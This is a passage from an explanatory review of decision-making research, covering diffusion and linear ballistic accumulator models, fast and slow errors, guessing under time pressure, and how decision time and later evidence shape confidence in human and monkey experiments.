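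The model still missed the fast errors in the second-fastest setting even when the fastest was left out. It also failed to reproduce how the spread of response times relative to their mean, and the skew of their distribution, both fell and then rose again as the pressure eased. When Rafiei and Rahnev fitted every combination of contrast and pressure separately, time pressure affected nearly every parameter, and its standardised effect was slightly larger on the drift rate than on the boundary.

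They rejected the possibility that people in the fastest setting had only reacted to the appearance of the patch, because accuracy there was reliably above chance and each person's results formed a continuous line across all five settings. They suggested that people set an internal deadline that varies from trial to trial, and that a short deadline leads to a quick answer based on little evidence. They listed fast guesses among the extensions that might help the model, but did not test them.

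### Guesses in the same data

Defenders of the diffusion model replied the same year with a new analysis of the data from all 20 people, in which they looked at the quickest answers separately. In the fastest setting, people got 56.6% right overall, but only 51.7% right when they answered within 300 milliseconds, which the defenders could not distinguish from chance. Some people's response times had two peaks, one on each side of about 300 milliseconds. Everyone but one person had a quickest answer of 31 milliseconds, which is far too short for a reaction to the patch, so those people must have pressed the key in anticipation.

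The defenders then fitted a mixture model. On some trials the person guesses, with 50% accuracy and response times drawn from a normal distribution that stays the same throughout the experiment. On the rest, the response comes from an ordinary diffusion process. They let the share of guesses change with time pressure but not with contrast, since someone who ignores the patch cannot be affected by how clear it is. The fitted share was about 75% in the fastest setting and fell to nearly zero as the pressure eased. The model reproduced the change from slightly fast errors to faster ones and then to slow ones, along with the other two patterns that the standard model had failed to reproduce.

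People can perform above chance while mostly guessing, so the above-chance accuracy that Rafiei and Rahnev cite doesn't rule out frequent guessing. If three quarters of the answers are guesses and overall accuracy is 56.6%, the remaining quarter must be about 76% correct. The continuous line across settings is also weak evidence against guessing, because mean accuracy and mean response time both move steadily towards the values for pure guessing as someone guesses more often. The five people whom Rafiei and Rahnev excluded for being too slow may have been the ones who refused to guess.

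Rafiei and Rahnev showed that the standard model cannot fit these data if only the boundary changes with time pressure. The model's defenders accept this, since their own version adds guesses and also lets non-decision time change. In that version, a single set of drift rates was enough for all five speed settings, which restored an assumption that Rafiei and Rahnev had questioned. A model without guesses would count any guesses as real decisions based on weak evidence, which may be why the drift rate appeared to fall when people hurried.

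Some of the dispute is still open. The mixture's fit is good by the field's standards but imperfect. Its average misfit score was 654, above the limit of about 500 for an exact model, though the defenders regard scores up to twice the limit as good when each person gives close to 5,000 answers. The mixture also predicts slower times than were observed for the quickest tenth of answers in the fastest setting. Nobody in the exchange compared it with a model in which an internal deadline varies, although Rafiei and Rahnev's simulations with a variable boundary did not produce the other two patterns. Because the mixture keeps starting-point variability, we cannot tell from its fit how much of the 38-millisecond difference came from guesses and how much from bad starting points.

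### A race without noise

Race models can be even simpler and still produce both fast and slow errors. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) removes the moment-to-moment noise used in the diffusion model. In its linear ballistic accumulator, each option has a tally that races in a straight line towards a shared threshold. Each tally starts at a random height between 0 and an upper limit, and rises at a rate that varies randomly from trial to trial but is higher on average for the correct option. A tally's time to reach the threshold is the distance from its starting height to the threshold, divided by its rate.

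Suppose that on one trial the correct tally starts at 0.2 and rises by 3 units a second, while the wrong one starts at 0.6 and rises by 2. With a threshold of 1, the wrong tally finishes first, in 0.20 seconds against 0.27 for the correct one. With a threshold of 2, the correct tally finishes first, in 0.60 seconds against 0.70. At the lower threshold, a person makes a quick mistake that more caution would have prevented. In the model, the threshold under time pressure is at or near the upper limit of the starting heights, so a tally that starts near that limit finishes almost at once. The quickest answers are then about equally likely to be right or wrong. Tallies that start lower take longer to finish, which gives the faster-rising correct tally time to overtake the wrong one.

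When people are careful, the threshold is higher and the starting heights matter less. Most errors then happen because the wrong tally rises faster than the correct one on that trial. But the wrong tally has a lower average rate, so it tends to rise more slowly when it wins than the correct tally does when it wins, which makes errors slower than correct answers. For example, if the average rates are 3 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the winning rate averages 3.29 when the correct tally is faster and 2.92 when the wrong one is.

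Brown and Heathcote fitted the model to the same brightness data as Ratcliff and Rouder, with the same number of parameters. It reproduced the change from slow errors to fast ones in all three students. One student, J.F., saw the easiest squares 44 times in the speed blocks and got 40 right, averaging 331 milliseconds for correct responses and 265 for the four errors. However, the range of starting heights had to change with the instructions to fit the data. K.R.'s range was about four times as wide in the accuracy blocks, where the threshold was only 20% above the top of the range. It's not obvious why being careful should make a person's starting point vary so much more. A version with the range in fixed proportion to the threshold fitted slightly worse.

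The linear ballistic accumulator fitted Rafiei and Rahnev's data even worse than the standard diffusion model did and missed all three patterns, though the version they tested had no guessing process. When Heathcote and Love applied the accumulator to an experiment in which people decided whether strings of letters were words, it matched the large effect of the speed instructions only if hurrying changed the tallies' rates as well as their thresholds.

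The same problem arose in a blind test by Dutilh and colleagues, which Smith and Lilburn (2020) describe in *Vision for the blind*. Seventeen teams received pairs of conditions from a moving-dots experiment and had to work out what differed between them. The teams identified many of the changes correctly, but often reported a change in non-decision time where none was intended. Users of both models also tended to attribute part of the effect of an instruction to hurry to a change in how easy the dots were to read. Smith and Lilburn suspect this happened because people may need several hundred milliseconds to form a clear impression of the dots' motion, while both models assume that the evidence arrives at full strength at once. A fitted change in drift rate under time pressure is therefore poor evidence about what the person did differently.

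### Telling a guess from a bad start

The two explanations predict different relationships between accuracy and response time. In the earlier example with starting points of +0.5 and −0.5, the quickest answers come from trials in which the evidence had only half a unit to travel. They are right 73% of the time, as they would be with a boundary of 0.5. On the slowest trials, the evidence has wandered so long that its starting point no longer matters, and 88% of answers are right, as they would be if every trial had started at 0. Accuracy rises gradually between these two. If the fast errors are guesses, accuracy stays at 50% for the quickest answers and climbs once real decisions begin to arrive. Guesses that are quick enough also form a separate peak in the distribution of response times.

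To see such patterns, researchers usually sort answers into groups by response time and plot the accuracy of each group. van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen (2018), in *Fast and slow errors*, point out that the result depends on the number of groups. Quick mistakes stand out in a narrow first group but become diluted in a wide one. They propose fitting a smooth curve to the individual answers. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the boundary, the probability that an answer at time t is correct is

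1 / (1 + exp(β(t − δ) + γ/(t − δ) − α)).

Here α sets the highest accuracy, β sets how fast accuracy falls among slow answers, γ controls the rise among quick ones, and δ is the earliest possible response time. In simulations with 200 answers, the correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.89 for β but only 0.53 for γ, so the curve detects slow errors better than fast ones. The curve also has no flat stretch at 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If γ is above zero, accuracy instead drops towards zero as t approaches δ. A cluster of guesses would therefore look like an unusually steep early rise, and could easily be mistaken for a bad start.

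Comparing easy and hard questions is a better way to tell guesses from answers that started near a boundary. Guesses are right half the time on both. With starting points of +0.5 and −0.5 and boundaries at ±1, the quickest answers would be right 88% of the time at a drift rate of 2 (easy questions) and 62% of the time at a drift rate of 0.5 (hard questions). The comparison fails if some trials start right beside a boundary, because the very quickest answers are then close to chance at any difficulty, as they are in the linear ballistic accumulator under time pressure. Even then, accuracy should start to rise almost immediately as response times increase, and sooner on easy questions. A second peak of answers that stay at 50% on both easy and hard questions is much harder to explain without guessing.

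## How decision time informs confidence

An experimenter can sort answers by response time to see which are more likely to be wrong. The people answering have a similar clue, since they have some sense of how long they took to decide. In 1960 R. J. Audley proposed, in *A stochastic model for individual choice behavior*, that decision time determines confidence, meaning how strongly a person believes their answer is correct. Henmon had found a relationship between the two in judgments of lines in 1911, and in 1934 Volkmann wrote a formula in which confidence falls as 1/t, where t is the time taken. Vickers reviews these and later attempts to relate them in *Where Does the Balance of Evidence Lie with Respect to Confidence?*

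Whether a person should trust a quick answer more than a slow one depends on what they do not know about the question.

### What the time adds

In the diffusion model, the evidence always has the same magnitude when a person answers, at +a or −a. *Metacognition in human decision-making* points out that if confidence depended only on the evidence at that moment, people would be equally sure of every answer. Only the decision time differs between answers, so Ratcliff proposed in 1978 that confidence falls as decision time rises.

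In 1884, Peirce and Jastrow proposed that confidence is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of being right. In the diffusion model those log odds are 2av, but a person does not normally know the drift rate v. If an experimenter makes all the displays equally hard and announces how hard they are, only the direction is in doubt. The odds of a correct answer are then exp(2av) to 1 however long the decision took, by the mirror-image argument that gives errors and correct answers equal times. With a = 1 and v = 0.5, the person should be 73% sure whether the answer was quick or slow, so Audley's idea is wrong in this case.

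When half the displays are easy, with a drift rate of 2, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.5, accuracy falls with decision time even if the boundary stays at 1. The person does not know which displays are easy. Easy displays seldom take long, so they account for 68% of the answers given at 0.25 seconds, 34% of those given at 1 second and 7% of those given at 2 seconds. Accuracy at these times is 90%, 82% and 75%. It cannot go below 73%, the accuracy on the hard displays.

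Difficulty usually varies more smoothly than that, and some questions offer almost no evidence either way. Here, let +a stand for the answer "right" and −a for "left", since the person cannot know which boundary is correct. The drift rate is positive when "right" is correct. Across questions, it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so both answers are equally likely to be correct and weak evidence is more common than strong evidence.

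Suppose the evidence reaches +a after t seconds. A drift rate of v makes any path that ends there exp(av − v²t/2) times as probable as it would be with no drift, whatever route the path took. Before the question appeared, the plausibility of v was proportional to exp(−v²/(2s²)). Multiplying the two gives a normal curve in v, with mean a/(t + 1/s²) and variance 1/(t + 1/s²). The answer "right" is correct if v is above zero, so the chance that it is correct is

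P(correct given t) = Φ(a / √(t + 1/s²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. By symmetry the same formula holds for "left".

| Boundary and spread of drift rates | After 0.25 s | After 1 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, s = 0.5 | 69% | 67% | 64% |
| a = 1, s = 1 | 81% | 76% | 67% |
| a = 1, s = 2 | 92% | 81% | 69% |
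| a = 2, s = 1 | 96% | 92% | 81% |

When s is 0.5, nearly all the questions are hard, so a quick answer is little reason for more confidence. When s is 2, many questions are easy and these produce most of the quick answers, so a decision that takes 4 seconds is probably about a hard question. As s grows without limit, the formula becomes Φ(a/√t). Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, credit Moreno-Bote with this result, which means that a person who finds every drift rate equally plausible should base their confidence on the evidence divided by the square root of the decision time.

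The formula assumes a constant boundary. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, varied the cost of time to test whether people require less evidence as a decision goes on. If they do, confidence in late answers should be even lower. With s = 1, if the boundary has dropped from 1 to 0.5 by the fourth second, an answer given then has a 59% chance of being right instead of 67%.

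Announcing the difficulty still leaves the drift variability that comes from the person, who, as *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* notes, may process the same evidence better on one trial than on another. If the drift rate for one question varies around a mean v with standard deviation η, the odds of a correct answer at time t work out as

exp(2av / (1 + η²t)) to 1.

When a, v and η all equal 1, the chance of being right is 88% for the fastest answers and falls to 73% after 1 second and 60% after 4 seconds.

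### A bet that a monkey can decline

Because animals cannot rate their confidence, researchers can instead let them decline a gamble. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots moved. The monkeys answered with an eye movement, earning a drink if they were correct and nothing if they were wrong. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Instead of choosing a direction, the monkeys could look at this target for a guaranteed drink about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer.

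The monkeys took the sure drink more often when few dots moved together and when the display was short. They could have learned this from the look of the display, but they were also picking out the trials on which their own evidence was good. When they turned the sure drink down, they were more accurate than on trials with the same motion strength and duration where it wasn't offered, even when the same dots were repeated frame for frame. Kiani and Shadlen explained the choices with a diffusion model in which the monkey takes the sure drink when its chance of being right is too low. That chance depends on both how much evidence has accumulated and how much time has passed. They fitted three parameters to the accuracy on trials without the sure drink and to how often the monkeys took it. The fitted model then predicted the accuracy on trials where the monkeys turned it down, with an R² of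 0.95.

The experimenter set the viewing time, so this experiment could not distinguish long decisions from long displays.

### Choice and certainty in one eye movement

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, asked six people to judge whether dots moved up or down and let them answer when they were ready. One horizontal bar lay above the dots and another below, each shaded from red at the left end, for a pure guess, to green at the right end, for full certainty. People looked at the upper or lower bar to give the direction, and where they looked along the bar gave their certainty. Using a single eye movement for both was meant to keep people from thinking further between answering and rating their certainty. Each person completed between 1,400 and 3,000 trials, with a sound after each one to mark the answer as right or wrong.

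Kiani and colleagues found that certainty fell as response time rose at every motion strength, and rose with motion strength at any given response time. Both relations appeared in all six people, though some relied more on time and others more on the motion. To check whether chance periods of stronger motion in the random dots could have caused both quick answers and high certainty, they measured the motion actually present on each trial and repeated identical displays. Slower answers still came with less certainty.

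Errors took 13% to 65% longer than correct answers, depending on the person, and people were less confident in them. Among errors, people were more confident in the quick ones. For five of the six participants, confidence fell with response time at statistically indistinguishable rates for errors and correct answers. This is expected if people base their confidence on how long they took to answer, because they don't know which answers are wrong.

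Five of the six people were more confident in their errors when the motion was strong. If confidence depended only on how far the evidence lay from the dividing line between "up" and "down", they should have been less confident, since strong evidence for "up" leaves little room for a convincing "down". One explanation, which *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* also gives, is that strong motion makes decisions faster, including errors, and people are more confident in faster decisions. With a boundary of 1, the mean decision time is 0.48 seconds at a drift rate of 2 and 0.92 seconds at a drift rate of 0.5. A person who applies the formula with s = 1 would be 79% sure after 0.48 seconds and 76% sure after 0.92 seconds, even when both answers are wrong.

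However, Hellmann and colleagues list many experiments in which people are less sure of their errors on easier questions, as well as several that support Kiani and colleagues' result. Kiani and colleagues expected that asking for the confidence rating after the answer would weaken or reverse their result, because people would have time to notice their mistakes.

A model fitted only to response times predicted each person's accuracy fairly well, with an average R² of 0.62. Someone who had learned through practice and feedback how response time relates to accuracy could use time to judge how confident to be. But motion strength also affected people's certainty at a given response time, so they were not relying on time alone. Kiani and colleagues therefore modeled a separate tally of evidence for each direction and let certainty depend on the size of the losing tally as well as on time.

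### Early evidence and confidence

Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012), in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of data. They asked which moments of a display matter for the choice and which for confidence. Nineteen people watched moving dots for 700 milliseconds, chose a direction and then rated their confidence. Five others decided which of two patches of flickering bars was brighter. They answered in their own time, pressing one of four keys to give both their choice and whether their confidence was high or low. The brightness of each bar changed at random every 40 milliseconds, and the researchers worked backwards from the answers to the flickers that preceded them.

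Random fluctuations in the display affected the choice for about 0.73 seconds in both experiments, but they affected confidence for only about the first 0.26 seconds with the dots and 0.19 seconds with the bars. Confidence rose with the evidence for the chosen option but hardly changed with the evidence for the other one.

Early evidence has a large effect on confidence because it affects decision time. Strong evidence at the start brings the total most of the way to the boundary, so the answer comes quickly, whereas strong evidence later arrives when the decision is already slow. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted several models to the data from the bars, and the best one used two partly linked tallies and made confidence depend on decision time. Models that based confidence on the gap between the tallies fitted worse, because in most versions evidence for the losing option affected confidence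 more than evidence for the winning one, the opposite of what people did.

None of this shows that people use decision time to judge how confident they are. A faint display makes people both slow and unsure, so slow responses and low confidence would go together even in someone who ignored the time and noticed only that the display was faint. Holding the display constant does not fully solve the problem, since a lapse of attention could also make someone both slow and unsure. Being unsure may also slow people down, if they hold back an answer in the hope of finding a better one. And in the bars experiment, a single keypress gave both the choice and the confidence rating, so some of the response time may have gone into deciding on the rating.

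A good fit does not show that people use decision time to judge their confidence. Hellmann and colleagues point out that models in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice also predict lower confidence for slow answers, without using decision time in the confidence calculation, and that such models had fitted earlier data better than race models did, even race models that included time in confidence. Hellmann and colleagues' own model divides the evidence by the elapsed time raised to a power λ. With λ = 0, time has no direct effect on confidence, while λ = 0.5 gives the square-root rule. They argue that time belongs in the calculation because an ideal observer would use it, and because confidence would otherwise move toward one extreme or the other the longer a person kept thinking.

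### Longer decisions with the same accuracy

Kiani and colleagues found a way to change decision time while changing almost nothing else. If people decide by adding up evidence, playing the last part of a display backwards should cancel the evidence from that part, and they would have to gather it again. On half of the trials in which 0% or 3.2% of the dots moved together, the researchers played the preceding 160 milliseconds of motion in reverse, starting between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In such weak displays, the reversed motion looked like any other random fluctuation, and none of the five people tested reported anything unusual.

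The reversal lengthened response times by 223 milliseconds on average. Accuracy at 3.2%, where people were right 74% to 81% of the time, did not change detectably in any of the five people or in the pooled data. Certainty fell significantly in four of the five, and also when Kiani and colleagues pooled the data (p = 10⁻⁷). The drop was about as large as the delay would predict, since the line relating certainty to response time had the same slope with and without the reversal.

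The reversal may have changed more than decision time. The pooled comparison of accuracy used 1,395 trials, too few to detect a drop of less than about 4.5 percentage points. The data did hint at a small drop, so Kiani and colleagues estimated how much it could have lowered certainty. In four of the five people, certainty fell by more than that. They also concede that the reversal cannot cancel the noise in the brain, which keeps accumulating in the meantime.

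The reversed motion might also have lowered people's confidence directly, because it was evidence against whichever option they were leaning towards. The results of Zylberberg and colleagues make this less likely. In their experiments, evidence for the rejected option and evidence after the first 300 milliseconds had little effect on confidence, and most of the reversed motion was one or the other.

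People seem to use decision time to judge how confident to be, and here that made them less confident even though they were right as often as before. With ordinary displays, slow decisions usually come from weak evidence, so slowness is a reasonable sign of doubt. These people treated it the same way when the delay had another cause.

### When a quick answer misleads

The same rule can make people too sure. Extra noise in the evidence makes the total reach a boundary sooner, so decisions become faster but less accurate. A person who does not notice the noise will take the speed as a sign that the question is easy. For a boundary of 1 and a drift rate of 0.5, doubling the variance of the noise cuts the mean decision time from 0.92 to 0.49 seconds and accuracy from 73% to 62%. If the person kept applying the formula with s = 1, their confidence would rise slightly, from 76% to 79%. Zylberberg,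 Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, tested this prediction with dot displays that mimicked extra noise in the visual brain. Both humans and monkeys decided faster and with more confidence.

Vickers reports a similar result from a task that presents the evidence piece by piece, so the experimenter can observe it. Twenty people watched a series of horizontal lines stretching left or right from a central mark and judged which side the lines favoured on average. Vickers doubled or tripled both the average length and its variability, which left each line exactly as informative relative to the noise, yet people answered faster and were more confident.

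A companion experiment had the opposite result. When Vickers kept the average constant and raised only the variability, people became slower, less accurate and less sure. The experiment had only three participants, and the difference may also come from what they could see. People can easily notice very uneven lines and ask for more evidence, whereas the dot displays gave little sign that anything had changed.

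People can fail to notice part of the time they take to respond, and their confidence can reflect only the time they notice. Zylberberg and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people estimated their own response times well when they had only one task. When a second task competed for their attention, they answered more slowly, but their estimates included none of the extra delay.

In *How Sure is the Driver?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) call the link between response time and confidence one of the most robust findings in the field. They add that it comes from simple laboratory tasks, so to go beyond these they had seventeen drivers in a simulator turn left in front of oncoming cars. Kiani and colleagues have the same reservation about their own result, which concerns decisions lasting from a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

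### Slower and surer

In every experiment so far, a person working under one instruction is less confident in their slower answers. This relation can reverse when the instruction changes. In the key experiment, published in 1982, Vickers and Packer alternated instructions to be fast with instructions to be accurate in a simple discrimination task. People told to be accurate took longer, got more right and were more confident. Neither Volkmann's formula nor any other in which confidence depends on time alone can account for this. In later experiments that Hellmann and colleagues cite, people were also less confident when they hurried.

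Vickers uses the result to argue against the diffusion model's version of the idea. The objection succeeds against Ratcliff's original proposal but not against Φ(a/√(t + 1/s²)), because in that formula the probability of being correct rises with the boundary a and falls with decision time t.

On a question with a drift rate of 0.5, a cautious rater with a = 2 takes more than three times as long as a hasty one with a = 1 and is right 88% of the time instead of 73%. The slower rater is therefore more reliable on average. But if difficulty varies between questions, each rater's slow answers are less accurate than their quick ones. With s = 1, the hasty rater is right 79% of the time after half a second and 67% after 4 seconds. The cautious rater is still right 84% of the time after 3 seconds.

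The cautious rater's advantage disappears when their answer takes 4t + 3/s² seconds, where t is the hasty rater's time. With s = 1, a cautious answer would have to take 5 seconds to be as doubtful as a hasty answer given after half a second. So an answer that takes 3 seconds could be good from one person and poor from another, and nobody can tell which without some idea of how cautious each person is.

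People making these judgments can take account of their own caution, and Vickers and Packer's experiment suggests that they do, though it's less clear that they always do. Baranski and Petrusic repeated the comparison in 1998 and found greater confidence under accuracy instructions only in the early sessions. They suggested that people may use confidence to set the boundary while they are still deciding. If someone keeps looking until reasonably sure, confidence partly determines decision time, so the relation between the two no longer measures how much people base their confidence on decision time.

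Vickers, Smith and colleagues (1985), in *Experimental paradigms emphasising state or process limitations*, found the same split across a wider set of conditions. Confidence was related to response time differently when they compared averages under different conditions ("macro" relations) than when they compared single trials under the same conditions ("micro" relations).

People can likewise be quick to give one particular answer for two reasons, which affect confidence differently. In a 1985 study that Vickers describes, people told to be readier with one of the two answers gave it more often and faster, but were less confident in it. People told, truthfully, that one answer would be correct more often also gave it more often and faster, but were more confident in it. The formula shows why. Suppose someone answers "right" after half a second with 0.5 units of evidence, and s is 1. The chance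 of being correct is 66%. If "right" is also the correct answer on three quarters of the trials, the odds triple and the chance rises to 85%. The response time and the evidence from the display are the same in both cases, but in the second the person also had good reason to expect "right".

The relation between time and confidence also reverses when the experimenter decides how long the evidence lasts. In Vickers's experiments with fixed sequences of flashes or lines, confidence rose with the length of the sequence, just as the monkeys declined the gamble less often after longer displays. The decision need not end at a boundary here, so a longer display provides more evidence. At a drift rate of 0.5, a person who settles on an answer only when the display stops is right 69% of the time after 1 second and 84% after 4 seconds.

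## Confidence from rival options and from evidence after the choice

People sometimes press a key and know at once that it was the wrong one. A formula that uses only the boundary and the decision time cannot explain this, because it assigns the same confidence to a correct answer and an error that took equally long. The person must have further information, which psychologists have looked for in the evidence for the losing option and in the evidence that people go on weighing after they have answered.

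### The gap between winner and loser

In a race model, the winning tally is always at its threshold when the person answers, but the losing tally can be anywhere below it. Vickers proposed that confidence depends on the difference between the two tallies, which psychologists call the balance of evidence.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and there is no noise. On an easy question, the correct tally rises by 2 units a second and the wrong one by 0.5. The correct tally wins after 0.5 seconds, when the other has reached 0.25, so the gap is 0.75. On a harder question, the tallies rise by 1.2 and 0.9. The correct tally wins after 0.83 seconds, when the wrong one has reached 0.75, so the gap is only 0.25. Slower decisions therefore come with less confidence, although the person pays no attention to time. If the person becomes more careful and raises the threshold to 2, the decisions take twice as long,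 but the gaps double to 1.5 and 0.5, so confidence rises. This agrees with Vickers and Packer's result.

The balance of evidence also predicts that people should be less confident in their errors on easier questions. On an easy question, the correct tally climbs fast, so when the wrong tally wins, the correct one is usually close behind and the person is unsure. On a hard question, the wrong tally can by chance finish far ahead of the correct one. Many experiments have found this pattern, but Kiani and colleagues' did not.

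In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg and colleagues tested how much the balance of evidence and the decision time each contribute to confidence. Four people judged whether dots moved left or right and answered by moving a handle to one of four targets, two on each side. On each side, people who chose one target earned 1 point if correct and lost 1 if wrong, while those who chose the other earned 2 or lost 3. The riskier target is the better bet only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so choosing it indicated confidence. The participants' own cut-offs for choosing it, estimated from the data, were between 71% and 78%.

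A race model that based confidence on both the balance of evidence and the decision time fitted the data from all four people best. Leaving out time lowered the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by between 63 and 1,180 across people. Leaving out the balance of evidence, which depends on the losing tally, lowered it by much more, between 2,301 and 3,749. The model overestimated how often most of these people would be confident when the dots moved entirely at random.

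### A second stage

Pleskac and Busemeyer (2007), in *A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence*, kept the diffusion model's single running total but dropped the assumption that it stops at the choice. In most experiments people choose first and rate their confidence afterwards, so they can keep weighing the evidence in between. In the two-stage model, the total reaches a boundary, which determines the choice, and then continues for a time τ (tau) with the same drift rate and noise. The person then compares the final total with a set of cut-offs to pick a confidence category, such as "doubtful" or "fairly confident". Pleskac and Busemeyer published a fuller version in 2010.

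The total starts the second stage at +a after a correct answer and at −a after an error. Over the next τ seconds it moves by vτ on average, with a variance of τ, whichever boundary it came from. The average evidence for the chosen answer is therefore a + vτ after a correct answer and a − vτ after an error. The table uses a boundary of 1 and an interval of 0.7 seconds, which Pleskac and Busemeyer chose based on earlier experiments.

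| Question | Average evidence for the chosen answer, if correct | Average evidence for the chosen answer, if wrong | Correct answers that the evidence now contradicts | Errors that the evidence now contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (v = 0.5) | 1.35 | 0.65 | 5% | 22% |
| Medium (v = 1) | 1.70 | 0.30 | 2% | 36% |
| Easy (v = 2) | 2.40 | −0.40 | 0.2% | 68% |

The last column shows why people recognise some errors at once. An error on an easy question comes from a short run of misleading evidence, and the evidence that follows is strong and favours the other answer. On the medium question, 12% of all answers are wrong, but about 70% are wrong among those that the evidence ends up contradicting.

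The model also explains why people are surer on easier questions, where the later evidence is stronger, and when they have been careful, because the second stage then starts from a higher boundary. It also reproduces the rise in confidence with viewing time when the experimenter decides how long a display lasts.

However, the two stages alone do not explain why people are less sure of their slower answers. For a given drift rate, the evidence that arrives after the choice does not depend on how long the choice took. Pleskac and Busemeyer therefore let the drift rate vary from trial to trial, as Ratcliff had done to explain slow errors. A high drift rate produces a quick answer and then strong evidence in its favour. In the earlier equal mix of easy questions (v = 2) and hard ones (v = 0.5), the evidence for the chosen answer 0.7 seconds after the choice averages 1.97 for answers given at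 0.25 seconds and 1.25 for answers given at 2 seconds. This effect is in the right direction but too small. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* reports that confidence was more closely tied to response time in Pleskac and Busemeyer's 2010 data than their model predicted.

Ratings also distinguish right answers from wrong ones better when people hurry their choices. In the model, the average totals after correct answers and after errors lie 2vτ apart, where v is the drift rate and τ is the interval between choice and rating. Each group has a standard deviation of √τ, so the averages are 2v√τ standard deviations apart, regardless of the boundary. Earlier experiments by Baranski and Petrusic suggest that the interval grows when people rush. People took about 500 to 650 milliseconds to give a rating when accuracy was stressed, and about 700 to 900 when speed was. With v = 1, lengthening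 the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds widens the separation from 1.55 to 1.79 standard deviations.

A confidence rating can in this way make up for much of the accuracy lost in a hasty choice. At a drift rate of 1, a person with a boundary of 0.5 chooses correctly 73% of the time. If that person weighed the evidence for another 0.9 seconds and then picked whichever answer it favoured, they would be right 86% of the time. A more careful person, with a boundary of 1, would improve only from 88% to 90% by weighing the evidence for another 0.6 seconds.

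### Changes of mind

If evidence keeps building after a choice, people should sometimes change their minds. Van den Berg and colleagues tested this with a task in which the dots disappeared as soon as the hand left its starting position, so any later change of mind had to come from information already passing through the eyes and brain. Most movements went straight to a target, but on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, depending on the person, the hand set off towards one target and swerved to another.

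All four people changed their confidence more often than their choice of direction. When they changed direction, they corrected an error more often than they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, though for one person this difference could have been due to chance. On trials with either kind of change, people earned on average between 0.72 and 1.12 points more than they would have by staying with their first target.

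Because the dots moved partly at random, the researchers could check which moments of the display affected people's responses. Random fluctuations influenced the first choice and the first level of confidence until about 400 milliseconds before the hand moved. Later fluctuations predicted the swerves. Late motion in the chosen direction preceded changes from low to high confidence, and late motion in the opposite direction preceded changes to low confidence or to the other answer. The race model reproduced this pattern when the two tallies continued for another 0.24 to 0.40 seconds. People also switched sides only when the evidence favored the other answer by more than a slight margin, perhaps because redirecting the hand takes effort.

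Van den Berg and colleagues calculated how well confidence separated correct first choices from wrong ones, using the confidence indicated by the target people first headed for and then by the target they reached. The final confidence did better in 18 of 19 comparisons, 13 of them statistically reliable. If they had asked for a choice and then a rating, as most experimenters do, they would have seen only the final confidence. They could easily have concluded that people judge their own decisions with a separate faculty, even though a few hundred milliseconds of extra evidence was enough to explain the difference.

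### Why confidence in errors can rise or fall

The interval between choice and rating may also explain why results differ on whether confidence in errors rises or falls as questions get easier. Calder-Travis and colleagues point out that Kiani and colleagues, who found that it rises, collected the choice and the rating together. An experiment that found that it falls asked for the rating after the choice.

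When people choose and rate their confidence at the same time, they are more confident in errors on easy questions than on hard ones because the easy-question errors are quicker, provided that the drift rate does not also vary for internal reasons. When they give the rating later, evidence against the error has had time to arrive, and easy questions provide the most of it.

The formula for the chance of being right, from the previous section, gives rough numbers for this if the evidence at the time of the rating replaces the boundary and the total time spent accumulating evidence replaces the decision time. With a = 1, s = 1, and average decision times and later evidence, confidence would be as follows.

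| When the person gives the rating | Hard question (v = 0.5) | Easy question (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| With the choice, right or wrong | 76% | 79% |
| 0.7 seconds later, after a correct answer | 80% | 95% |
| 0.7 seconds later, after an error | 66% | 39% |

With these numbers, the order for errors reverses when the rating comes only about 0.08 seconds after the choice. To see confidence in errors rise as the task gets easier, an experimenter must therefore keep people from weighing even a little more evidence between the choice and the rating.

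Yu and colleagues varied the interval between the choice and the confidence rating. A longer wait lowered people's confidence in their errors but hardly changed their confidence in correct answers. They suggested that the accumulated evidence leaks away over time. Calder-Travis and colleagues show that the result can be explained without a leak. After a correct answer, the later evidence raises confidence while the extra time lowers it, so the two effects roughly cancel, whereas after an error both lower confidence.

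They then ran a preregistered study, fixing their predictions and tests before collecting data. They analysed data from 48 people, who judged which of two flickering clouds contained more dots on average and then marked their confidence on an arc from "Definitely wrong" to "Definitely correct". In some blocks people answered when they were ready, after about 2 seconds on average. In the others they had to wait until the clouds disappeared.

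When people decide for themselves when to answer, the total evidence is at the boundary when they choose. Once response time is known, the evidence that came before the choice therefore adds no information about confidence. Evidence still in transit should matter, because it enters the total afterwards. Calder-Travis and colleagues estimated that about 300 milliseconds of the display were in transit when people responded. As predicted, this last stretch affected confidence more than the earlier evidence did, after they controlled for response time. This does not contradict the large effect of early evidence that Zylberberg and colleagues found, because Calder-Travis and colleagues held response time constant.

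Unexpectedly, in the blocks where people had to wait, confidence did not rise with the length of the display, although accuracy did. The study compared how well ten versions of the diffusion model, all with evidence in transit, explained more than 30,000 individual ratings. In the versions with a time penalty, confidence depends on X/(1 − γ + γt), where X is the evidence for the chosen answer, t is the time spent accumulating it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with drift variability. This is the rule from the previous section for a drift rate that varies around a known mean, with X in place of the boundary. The ratings were best explained by a penalty whose size was not quite right for the task. If people penalise time too heavily, the penalty can cancel the gain from a longer display.

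### A separate sense of clarity

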